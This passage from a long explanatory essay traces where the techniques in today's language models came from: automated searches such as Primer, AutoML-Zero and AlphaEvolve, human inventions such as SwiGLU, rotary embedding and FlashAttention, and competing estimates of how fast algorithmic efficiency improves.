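The starting point mattered more than the hurdles. In smaller trial searches, starting the population with the Transformer led to designs with an average perplexity of 4.50, better than the unmodified Transformer's 4.75. Starting with random designs led to an average of 5.23, worse than the Transformer, even though the search space contained it.

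The improvement also shrank as models grew. The Evolved Transformer beat the original Transformer by 0.7 BLEU at 7 million weights but by only 0.2 at more than 200 million. This trend made the design less promising for a field that was about to train models a thousand times larger.

Google's next attempt, *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021), held up better. It used evolutionary search to rearrange basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, and scored each design by how well it predicted text after a fixed amount of compute. Of the random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78% could not train for more than five minutes, so the search again started from the Transformer. The search tested about 25,000 candidates, at an average of 1.1 hours each.

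The winning design was a mixture of useful and useless changes. One of them multiplied some values by −1.12, with no meaningful effect, and another generally did harm. People then ran ablations to find the parts worth keeping. Two of these gave most of the gain:

- Squaring the output of ReLU, so that an input of 3 gives 9 and an input of −3 still gives 0.
- Mixing each query, key and value with those of the two preceding words, by a small convolution.

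At 537 million weights, the new design matched the original version of Google's T5 model with 4.2 times less compute. It needed half the compute of a baseline with newer human improvements. At a fixed model size, these savings grow the longer the baseline trains, so researchers could exaggerate them by training it for longer than makes sense, as So and colleagues acknowledge. The new design still had an advantage at 1.9 billion weights, where it needed a third of the compute.

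### Starting from empty programs

AutoML-Zero went furthest in removing human designs. Its programs started with no instructions, and evolution could add any of 65 operations from roughly high-school mathematics. People still supplied the outline of three parts, for setting up, predicting and learning from the correct answer.

Starting from nothing, the search rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation. It then improved on them on small image tasks by normalizing gradients and averaging weights from different points in training. It also added random noise that worked somewhat like dropout when examples were scarce, and lowered the learning rate over time when training had to be quick.

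Such a search needs very fast tests. Real and colleagues estimate that good programs can be as rare as 1 in $10^{12}$, even for a trivial task. Their software tested up to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, so 1,000 cores could test $10^{12}$ random programs in about 28 hours. If each test took ten days, as the 2014 translation network did, the same search would take 27 billion years on one machine. Evolutionary search needs far fewer tests than random search, but not few enough to make up for tests that slow.

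AutoML-Zero is good evidence that a machine can find known techniques without being given them, but weaker evidence that it can find unknown ones. Its tests used images reduced to between 8 and 256 numbers each, and the researchers recognized dropout and backpropagation in the resulting code because they already knew both.

### Lion, DiscoRL, ASI-Arch and AlphaEvolve

In 2023, some of the same Google researchers used evolution to find an optimizer. They started from AdamW and tested variants on small tasks. After they had removed redundant instructions from the winning program, a short rule called Lion remained. Leaving out weight decay, it is

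$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \alpha\,\text{sign}(0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t),$$

where $m$ is a running average of past gradients. The sign is 1 or −1, so every weight moves by exactly $\alpha$. Lion stores only one running average per weight, while Adam stores two. Its inventors reported using up to five times less compute to pretrain an image model. But on language models, Lion was at best modestly faster than AdamW in the tuned comparison by Wen and colleagues.

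DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in *Nature* in 2025, learned a rule for reinforcement learning without testing separate candidates. One neural network set the targets that a population of game-playing agents learned from, and gradient descent adjusted that network to increase the agents' reward. A rule learned on 57 Atari games outperformed the best human-designed rules on those games and also worked well on games it had not been trained on. The rule is itself a neural network. Real and colleagues had noted that earlier learned optimizers, also neural networks, were hard to interpret, and argued that an equation can be easier to transfer to new uses.

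By 2025 language models could propose candidate architectures. ASI-Arch, from a group based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, used them to write and test variants of linear attention. It ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 GPU-hours and produced 106 designs that the group called state of the art. The group titled its paper "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", after the program that beat a world champion at Go.

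Other researchers criticized the title as exaggerated because the gains and the models were small. The models had about 20 million weights in the first round and a few hundred million in the second. Picking the top scorers from 1,773 designs can also make them look better than they are. If all the designs were equally good and their scores differed only by random variation, the best score would still be about 3.4 standard deviations above the average. The group reduced this bias by retesting the leading designs at a larger size.

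The number of successful designs rose linearly with compute, at a hit rate of 6%, or one success per 190 GPU-hours. The group also presented this as a scaling law for discovery, but any search with a constant hit rate produces a straight line, and counting successes doesn't measure whether later designs were better than earlier ones.

The clearest practical savings came from AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Its language models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. According to Google, one result was a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of its computing resources worldwide. Another was a way of dividing up matrix multiplications that made one routine 23% faster and cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. Those two figures imply that the routine had taken only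 about 5% of the training time, so no improvement to it could have saved more than that.

The new routine performs the same multiplication as the old one, but faster. A program can therefore check within seconds that its answer is right and measure its speed, without training a model. Few of the landmark techniques in this history would have been so easy to evaluate.

### The bitter lesson and its premises

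The best-known argument for search is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argues that researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into AI systems, but that general methods able to use more compute, above all search and learning, have beaten these attempts in the long run. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The same year, the computer scientist Jeff Clune applied this reasoning to AI research itself, proposing "AI-generating algorithms" that would learn network designs, learning rules and training environments. Clune expected them to overtake design by hand. Yang (2026) similarly argues in *Continually Self-Improving AI* that AI can search more versions of a learning algorithm than people can.

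In chess and Go, the rules define every legal move and determine who won, so a program can play millions of games and score them exactly. Training methods are harder to score. Scoring can take a lot of compute, as with the Evolved Transformer, or nobody may know how to write a score. RLHF came from the second problem. A search in 2016 could not have found it by maximizing a score for how well a model does what people want, because no such score existed.

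Small tests are useful only if they predict the results of larger ones, and often they don't. Li and Talwalkar trained the winners of four DARTS searches for 100 passes through the data and then for 600. The network that ranked first after 100 passes ranked last after 600. One of Primer's changes, a much wider middle layer, helped greatly at 35 million weights but less in larger models. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, had AI agents design algorithms, which often did worse on data sets hidden from the agents than on the data used to develop them. Swish and squared ReLU still helped in larger networks, so small tests can work, especially for simple changes.

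The search space must also contain the important ideas. When Zoph and Le searched for better language models in 2016, all $6 \times 10^{16}$ of their candidates were recurrent, so no amount of compute would have found the Transformer, which appeared seven months later. Primer's larger search space could express self-attention, but good designs were so rare in it that the search had to start from one. None of these projects had a space both broad enough to include a major new idea and small enough to search from scratch.

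Sutton's argument concerns the long run, so a decade of modest results does not refute it. More compute allows more tests, and language models improve the candidates. AlphaEvolve can search a space as broad as almost any code because its language models can propose changes that are likely to work. But the models learned much of what they use from papers and programs written by people, and people still have to supply the method for scoring candidates.

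### Machine-found techniques in open models

Swish is the only one of these finds that is common in leading open models. Models from Llama to DeepSeek-V3 use it in SwiGLU, which multiplies the Swish of one set of values by a second set. SwiGLU normally fixes $\beta$ at 1, which makes Swish identical to the SiLU that Elfwing and colleagues had already proposed. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models instead set $\beta$ to 1.702, the number from Hendrycks and Gimpel's approximation. Inventing the function did not require the search, but the search probably helped it spread, since the Swish paper tested it on ImageNet and translation.

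Squared ReLU is more plausibly a machine's discovery. Other researchers had studied similar functions, but So and colleagues knew of no earlier work showing that such functions help Transformers. Several of Nvidia's open Nemotron models use squared ReLU, as do the record-setting programs in the GPT-2 speed contest. Some newer models, such as Kimi Linear, also apply short convolutions to queries, keys and values, though this resemblance doesn't prove that the idea came from Primer.

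MosaicML used the Lion optimizer to train its open MPT models in 2023, but AdamW and Muon are now the usual choices. Automated search did better with small image networks, where designs such as Google's EfficientNet came into wide use. In language models, search's lasting contribution so far is two activation functions. Each takes one line of code, and people had already proposed one of them.

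## Universities, companies and individuals behind today's language models

People, rather than automated search, found nearly all the techniques in today's language models. The famous techniques are a biased sample, so a fairer way to learn who invents them is to trace the parts of a finished model to their origins.

Peter Barnett did this for two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and wanted to know whether limits on computing hardware would slow the invention of better methods.

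### Barnett's catalog of 36 innovations

Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in the two models and three earlier ones they built on. For each, Barnett estimated the total FLOPs used for the experiments in the original paper, mostly by adding up the training compute of every model in it. The estimate for the Transformer paper is about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, including ablations, and its experiments ran on one machine with eight GPUs. Eight H100s, running at an assumed 40% of their top speed, could repeat them in three and a half hours.

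Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors did not have to train a whole model to check the result. Some still required a lot of hardware. Tests of one method for splitting a model across GPUs used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

Among the other 27, the compute behind an innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. The compute a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3, so spending on experiments roughly doubled each year. If the trend continues, the median compute will reach $10^{24}$ FLOPs in 2028.

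Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a cap on compute would have allowed. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that neither caps alone nor US export controls on AI chips are likely to dramatically slow the invention of new methods.

But "about half" is an average over a decade. The table uses a limit of $10^{21}$ FLOPs, a little less than GPT-2 needed.

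| Date of the paper | Innovations | Under $10^{21}$ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 12 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 6 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The catalog exaggerates this trend. Five of the eight innovations from 2024 are DeepSeek's own. A company can test its own ideas on large models and use them immediately, whereas an outsider's idea may take years to spread. Ideas from 2024 that were cheap to develop had little time to get into either model.

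The hardware result is weaker because Barnett could find hardware figures for only 23 of the 36. Six of the other 13 used more than $10^{23}$ FLOPs, which would take eight H100s about a year, so the true share under that limit is probably lower.

Researchers under a cap would use smaller models and stop bad runs sooner, so they could manage with less compute than the catalog suggests. But the papers leave out most failed experiments. If a group tests ten ideas for each one it publishes, the actual compute used is about ten times the published figure.

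### Industry's share

The catalog also gives each innovation a sector. Seven of the 36 came from universities and 29 from companies.

| Type of innovation | Total | From universities |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | 1 |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | 2 |
| Cheaper computation | 7 | 2 |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 |
| Training across many machines | 9 | 1 |
| Other training methods | 6 | 1 |

Companies dominate training across many machines partly because few universities have enough machines to encounter the problem. Compute also matters for other kinds of innovation. Six of the seven university innovations used less than $10^{21}$ FLOPs, compared with 12 of the 29 from companies. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, $10^{21}$ FLOPs on H100s costs about $1,700, which most university groups could afford. A hundred times as much compute costs about $170,000.

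The catalog somewhat understates universities' contribution. It omits older foundations such as Adam and attention, which came from universities, and residual connections, which Microsoft popularized. It also includes five of DeepSeek's own innovations, which Barnett sees as a sign that developers favor their own work. Adding the three foundations and removing DeepSeek's five raises universities' share from 19% to 26% (9 of 34), but companies still account for about three-quarters.

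An earlier count had similar results. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) examined the innovations used in the ten largest publicly documented language models. Google had originated 14 of these innovations, OpenAI five and Meta three. The count can't show what share came from universities, because it includes only innovations with at least one company affiliation. It also credits Google with layer normalization, although two of the three inventors were at the University of Toronto and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, worked at both. The study dropped weight decay from the list because it traces back to statistical methods much older than deep learning.

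Universities' role looks larger when measured by citations. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, looked at the 100 most cited machine learning papers from each year since 2010 and found that papers with only university authors made up a stable majority. Companies published far fewer papers than universities, but theirs attracted more citations, and companies more often wrote their leading papers with universities than alone.

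The measures can all be right because they count different things. Many highly cited papers are unrelated to language models, and a paper can help other researchers without changing how anyone trains a model. Adoption is the more relevant measure for questions about automating the work of AI companies.

### Secrecy in company research

Outsiders can see which innovations a model uses only when its developers publish that information. Cottier and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, three of the largest models of the time, because too little was public about how they worked. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training method. Barnett was able to study Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because their developers described them in detail, but warns that closed laboratories may have made innovations with quite different compute requirements.

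Some omissions are less deliberate. Google reported that when the loss suddenly jumped while it was training its PaLM model, it restarted from an earlier saved copy. Cottier and colleagues left this technique out of their analysis because they suspected that many other developers used it without mentioning it.

Industry's share of innovations is probably larger than it looks, because companies keep some of their innovations secret. Secrecy also hides independent discoveries. If three companies find the same method and none publishes it, a university group that finds it later will get the credit. Nobody outside the companies can tell how often this happens.

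### SwiGLU and "divine benevolence"

Counting innovations by institution also hides how much individuals contributed. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, wrote or co-wrote six of the papers on Cottier and colleagues' list. Those papers account for nine of the 26 innovations, all of them among Google's 14. He is the sole author of two, including the one that introduced SwiGLU.

In each Transformer layer, attention is followed by a feed-forward block. The ordinary version multiplies a word's vector by one matrix, applies an activation function such as ReLU, and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first step with a gated linear unit, which Yann Dauphin and colleagues had introduced in 2016:

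$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = \text{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. Suppose an entry of $xV$ is 3. If the matching entry of $xW$ is 2, Swish turns it into 1.76, and the result is $1.76 \times 3 = 5.28$. If it is −2, the result is $-0.24 \times 3 = -0.72$. $xW$ therefore controls how much of $xV$ gets through, much like the gates in highway networks. The third matrix adds weights, so Shazeer shrank all three by a third to keep the comparison fair.

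The table gives the logarithm of the perplexity after full training, where lower is better.

| Activation function | Ordinary block | Gated block |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| Sigmoid | not tested | 1.663 |
| None | not tested | 1.648 |

Every gated block beat every ordinary one. Most of the improvement came from the gating, since a gated block with no activation function achieved 0.029 of SwiGLU's 0.041 gain over ReLU. SwiGLU uses Swish, an activation function found by automated search. Swish was slightly worse than ReLU in the ordinary block and only 0.009 better in the gated one, and results varied by up to about that much when Shazeer repeated shorter runs. Machine search therefore contributed little to SwiGLU's success.

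Shazeer offered no explanation for the results and attributed them to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the reasons as poorly understood. By then, SwiGLU had spread to major model families such as PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

Shazeer's search covered only five options, all gated versions of a part that already worked elsewhere, and all five succeeded. A full training run took about 22 hours on a 32-core TPU, so he had little need for a theory to choose among them.

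### Rotary position embedding

By early 2021 researchers had proposed many alternatives to the sine waves that the original Transformer used to mark word order. Su (2021), a blog post by the Chinese researcher Su Jianlin, surveyed about a dozen. Several came from expanding the formula for an attention score into four terms and dropping or replacing some of them. Google's T5 model kept the term for position alone and dropped the two that mix position with content, while Microsoft's DeBERTa kept those two and dropped the term for position alone. Su joked that research often means listing all the combinations to see which is best.

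Near the end of the post, Su suggested a scheme of a different kind. *Transformer Upgrade Path*, from seven weeks later, gives the full derivation. Su began with a requirement: the position signal should go into each query and key separately, but the attention score should depend only on the distance between them. If $f(q, m)$ is the query $q$ after position $m$ has been added, and $k$ is a key at position $n$, then

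$$f(q, m) \cdot f(k, n) = g(q, k, m - n).$$

For vectors with two entries, a simple solution is to rotate each vector by an angle proportional to its position. Suppose a query and a key have length 1 and point the same way, and each position adds 10 degrees. If the query is at position 7 and the key at position 4, the model rotates them by 70 and 40 degrees, so they end up 30 degrees apart and the score is $\cos 30° \approx 0.87$. At positions 107 and 104, they are again 30 degrees apart, so the score is the same. The model splits longer vectors into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by its own angle per position.

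After the derivation, Su only had to choose the speeds. Su took them from those sine waves and tried letting the model learn them, but they barely changed.

Su's own tests were small. On a Chinese task of matching legal cases, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 69.8% when the model could read up to 1,024 tokens instead of 512. The open research group EleutherAI then read the blog posts and tested how well this approach, derived from first principles, worked in practice. In models with about 1.4 billion weights, rotary embedding reached a loss of 2.173, compared with 2.223 for T5's method and 2.240 for learned positions. Rotary embedding was soon used in EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and in PaLM, according to interdb.jp's *Positional Encoding*, and later in both models that Barnett studied.

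Rotary embedding is the clearest case of insight of these three innovations, because one stated requirement led almost directly to the method. Su's survey also describes a partial precedent, a 2020 paper by Benyou Wang and colleagues in which word vectors rotate with position, although that version required complex numbers throughout the network. *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) treats position embeddings as a possible limit on Sutton's bitter lesson, since most are fixed by human design. EleutherAI's result fits that view, because the fixed method beat one that the model could learn freely.

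### FlashAttention

An attention layer compares every word with every other, so a text of 1,000 words produces a million scores. For years researchers tried to save time by skipping or approximating some of them. Tri Dao was one of these researchers while a doctoral student at Stanford. In *FlashAttention 2*, a 2023 interview on the Latent Space podcast, Dao recalls learning from people who trained large models that they rarely used such methods, which did less arithmetic but often ran no faster.

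Ordinary attention spends most of its time writing the whole table of scores to the GPU's large main memory and reading it back. The GPU also has a much smaller memory on the chip, which is about ten times as fast. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided writing the table to main memory by handling the text in blocks small enough to stay on the chip.

The obstacle is softmax, which seems to need all the scores at once because the weights have to add up to 1. A program can get around this by keeping two running totals. In the earlier translation example, the words "European", "Economic" and "Area" had values of 10, 20 and 30 and scores of 0, 1 and 3. A block with the first two words gives

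$$e^0 \times 10 + e^1 \times 20 \approx 64.4 \quad \text{and} \quad e^0 + e^1 \approx 3.7.$$

Adding the third word brings the totals to about 666.9 and 23.8. Dividing the first by the second gives 28.0, as before, and the program never had to store the full list of weights.

During training, FlashAttention also recalculates some results instead of storing them. In one test on a version of GPT-2, this increased the amount of arithmetic by 13%, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

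Dao says most of the ideas were already in the literature. Systems engineers had long worked in blocks to reduce memory traffic, and a 2018 Nvidia paper had described the running totals. Two Google researchers, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats, had used them to break up the attention computation about six months before FlashAttention. FlashAttention still needed someone who knew both fields. Dao credits the Stanford group, led by Christopher Ré, with bringing together people who worked on theory, systems and applications such as detecting seizures. If a method failed on their task, the applications people said so instead of moving on to another task.

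FlashAttention, like Adam, recombined existing ideas for a specific and correct reason. It was also easy to check, because its output had to match that of ordinary attention.

### Small teams and large-scale tests

These three innovations came from a Google researcher working alone, a blogger who released code under the name of the company Zhuiyi Technology, and a university group. Although the settings differed, each innovation involved few people and experiments that took less than $10^{21}$ FLOPs.

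The rest of the catalog shows a similar pattern, with smaller teams generally using less compute. Twelve of the 36 papers have four authors or fewer, and 11 of those used less than $10^{21}$ FLOPs, compared with seven of the other 24. Seven of the 12 small teams worked at companies, so small-scale invention also happens outside universities. Team size may be more a result of compute use than a cause of it, since an experiment on thousands of GPUs needs many engineers regardless of who had the idea.

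If small teams can find new methods cheaply, large companies might mainly be needed to establish which ones work at scale, which is difficult. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) retested more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one shared setting, and most brought no improvement. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) similarly tested 20 newer changes. Only two passed a strict statistical test at 1.2 billion weights, and one of them made training break down in all three attempts at 3 billion.

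All of these changes had looked good to their inventors, who had already discarded their own failures. A company that picked published ideas at random would therefore succeed about one time in ten. Much of a large developer's research taste may consist of guessing which small results will hold up.

Rotary embedding fits this division of labor quite well, though EleutherAI, which is not a company, ran its first large-scale test. Meta later adjusted its rotation speeds for long texts, using about 100 times as much compute as Su's original experiments. AdamW and Muon also started with small experiments. But companies often both invent methods and test them at scale. OpenAI used about $6.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs in its work on a method for teaching models to fill gaps in the middle of a text, and DeepSeek used $8.6 \times 10^{22}$ to test it again before adopting it. Companies produced seven of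 the eight innovations from 2024, and six of those seven took more than $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs to develop or test.

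## A few large gains or many small ones

Barnett's catalog counts each innovation once, so the Transformer gets the same weight as a better way of splitting text into tokens. Researchers measure an innovation's size by its compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If an old method needs $10^{20}$ FLOPs to reach a certain loss and a new one needs $5 \times 10^{19}$, the gain is 2.

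Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that leading AI companies regularly find such gains, many by a factor of about 1.2, some about 2, and once in a while about 10 (quoted in Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Gains multiply, so it takes nearly 13 gains of 1.2 to match a single gain of 10. Whether the large gains or the small ones matter more therefore depends on how rare the large ones are.

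### Gains that grow with scale

An innovation is scale-dependent if its gain changes, usually upward, as training compute grows. The main example is the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated by training small models of both kinds. In the first version of their paper, the gain was 6.3 at $10^{15}$ FLOPs and 26 at $3 \times 10^{16}$. A power law through those two points is

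$$G(C) = 6.3\left(\frac{C}{10^{15}}\right)^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\log(26/6.3)}{\log 30} \approx 0.417.$$

At $10^{23}$ FLOPs this gives $6.3 \times (10^8)^{0.417} \approx 14{,}000$. The published figure for that scale was over 20,000, which also includes other innovations.

When an innovation's gain depends on scale, measured progress can continue steadily without any new inventions. Compute budgets for notable models have grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. With the exponent above, an unchanged Transformer's gain over the LSTM would grow by a factor of $4.1^{0.417} \approx 1.8$ each year. A researcher who compared the same models with an earlier Transformer would find no gain. In the current version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues put the growth relative to the LSTM at 63% a year.

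### The MIT experiments

The team, based mainly at MIT, began with ablations on a small Transformer. They measured how changes to components such as the activation function or the optimizer affected the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced that compute by less than a factor of 1.5. The gains also overlapped. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, compares an early Transformer with a modern one that uses SwiGLU and rotary embedding. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would have reduced compute by a factor of 3.5, but the actual reduction was a factor of 1.3.

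Next the team trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The gap between Transformers and LSTMs widened as the models grew, while the gap between early and modern Transformers hardly changed.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between more weights and more training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that favored weights. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, so that a hundredfold increase in compute allows ten times as many weights and ten times as much data. This became known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained with it. The earlier rule was wrong partly because it came from small models. At those sizes the two rules work about equally well, so the mistake wasted much compute only as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues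 calculated the gain from the new rule but did not test it. They also had to assume that developers had followed the rules, which is uncertain for many models.

The table shows their current extrapolation to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, the level of notable models in 2023. Because gains multiply, counting doublings is the fair way to divide up the total.

| Change | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
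| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 8.5 |
| Chinchilla balance of data and weights | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Everything else included | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 |

The first two rows make up 88% of the doublings. According to MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that did the study, they made up 91% in the paper's first version, which extrapolated to $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs.

The LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ FLOPs, so these totals depend on extending a curve by five orders of magnitude or more, and small differences at the start change them greatly. Forethought gives the first version's second point as a gain of 28 at about $10^{17}$ FLOPs. Using that point in the power law lowers the gain at $10^{23}$ FLOPs from 14,000 to less than 3,000. An LSTM with better settings might also narrow the gap, and few researchers have studied how best to scale one.

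The conclusion that two changes dominate is more reliable than the totals. It held when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the scaling exponents by 25% in either direction. Their curve also gives a gain of 77 at 2017 compute levels. One earlier estimate for roughly that period was 60, and another was 20 to 50. All of these are well above the gain in the smallest models, so the Transformer's advantage very probably grew with scale, at least up to 2017 compute levels.

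However, the list of large changes may be too short. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, so it can have more weights without a matching increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues gave this design a fixed gain of 2. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOPs and 20 at $10^{20}$, both growing with scale. Their estimates differ, but either would make mixture-of-experts a third large change.

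### Estimates of yearly progress

The total of 3,360 is well below the usual estimate. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had made language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of nearly 3 times a year. Ho's later *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale and estimated a gain of about 6 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked only at models that reached a given level of ability with less compute than any earlier model. Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026, and his best guess was 10 times a year.

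| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, relative to the LSTM | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5 to 64) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6 (2 to 50) |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training | 10 (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

The ranges are wide because developers seldom publish their training compute and because models soon reach the top scores on most tests. One common method measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. With few models to compare, this can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, over a year. Statistical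 models avoid such results, but they require other assumptions. Ho's 2024 study assumed that every developer's methods were equally good at any given time, and Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the study's estimate.

Ho still thinks methods become several times as efficient each year, since quite different ways of estimating the rate give results in that range. But GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at 10 times a year the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, and the two architectures don't look different enough to explain that.

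### Better data as the explanation

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data explains most of the improvement credited to algorithms. Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to more training data that is also much closer to the tasks used to test models. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge admits that the argument rests on experience rather than detailed evidence, and suggests testing it by training old and new architectures on old data and on new data, with the same compute.

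Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran much the same test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a model recipe and a public data set from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained models on the combinations with up to $10^{19}$ FLOPs, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes by a factor of 3.7. As in the MIT ablations, the gains overlapped. Data and recipes together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44.

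These figures depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks mostly consist of questions in everyday English. Data quality may also matter less in large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at small scale but hurt performance when there was enough compute.

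Patel and Han's result conflicts less with the MIT study than it seems to. Gundlach and colleagues compared architectures by their loss on the same kind of text and ran no experiments on data, so they could not have measured most of the gains from better data. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their result excludes the switch to the Transformer, the largest architectural change. Together, the experiments suggest one very large change in architecture around 2017, followed by years in which better data improved efficiency more than better architectures did.

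Patel and Han think the main benefit of work on models was to keep training stable and affordable as models grew, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure. They therefore don't conclude that this work was unimportant.

Much of the progress in training data looks like search. Researchers can filter a dataset in several ways, train a small model on each version and keep the version whose model scores best. Patel and Han credit the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with observing that automated researchers could find many such improvements by running experiments like these.

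### Anthropic's evidence from 2026

AI companies have much better data on these questions than outsiders, and Anthropic released some in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs to train. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

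This supports the high estimates of yearly progress, but it doesn't show what the progress consists of, since "algorithmic" progress can include better data. The compute for a single training run also leaves out the compute used for the experiments behind it and for any larger model that generated its training data.

Kaplan's figures show that a large part of recent progress came after pretraining. 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on the post, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The MIT experiments and Patel and Han's covered only pretraining, so they missed gains of this kind.

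Even a company's own figures depend on how it measures them. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOPs in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. If the old methods would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOPs to match the new model, the gain is about 3.3. But if the company tests the new methods at the 2025 scale, it might find a gain of only 2.5. The difference comes from using more compute. It is small here because compute only tripled, whereas a comparison with the LSTM includes many years of growth in compute.

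### How lumpy progress is

The economist Robin Hanson has long asked how "lumpy" AI progress is, meaning whether it comes mainly from a few big advances or from many small ones. He expects AI to resemble most other technologies, where most of the progress comes from small advances. (Stephen Hanson, who invented the stochastic delta rule, is a different person.)

The MIT results count against Hanson's view for architectures, since a single change accounted for 8.5 of 11.7 doublings. Reasoning models may be another large gain. Ho and a colleague estimated that early ones improved results on certain science and mathematics tests as much as using about ten times the pretraining compute would have. The gains from data fit Hanson's view better, because they came from many separate improvements in collecting and filtering text.

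The answer also depends on what counts as one advance. The Transformer combined mostly older parts, and the MIT team compared the whole combination with the LSTM. Counting each part separately would show smaller gains.

Smooth trends in performance do not show that progress came from many small ideas, because the benefits of a single scale-dependent innovation grow for years as developers increase training compute. For example, the Transformer was a sudden change in design, but its estimated gain over the LSTM kept growing after 2017.

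### Ideas that work small and fail large

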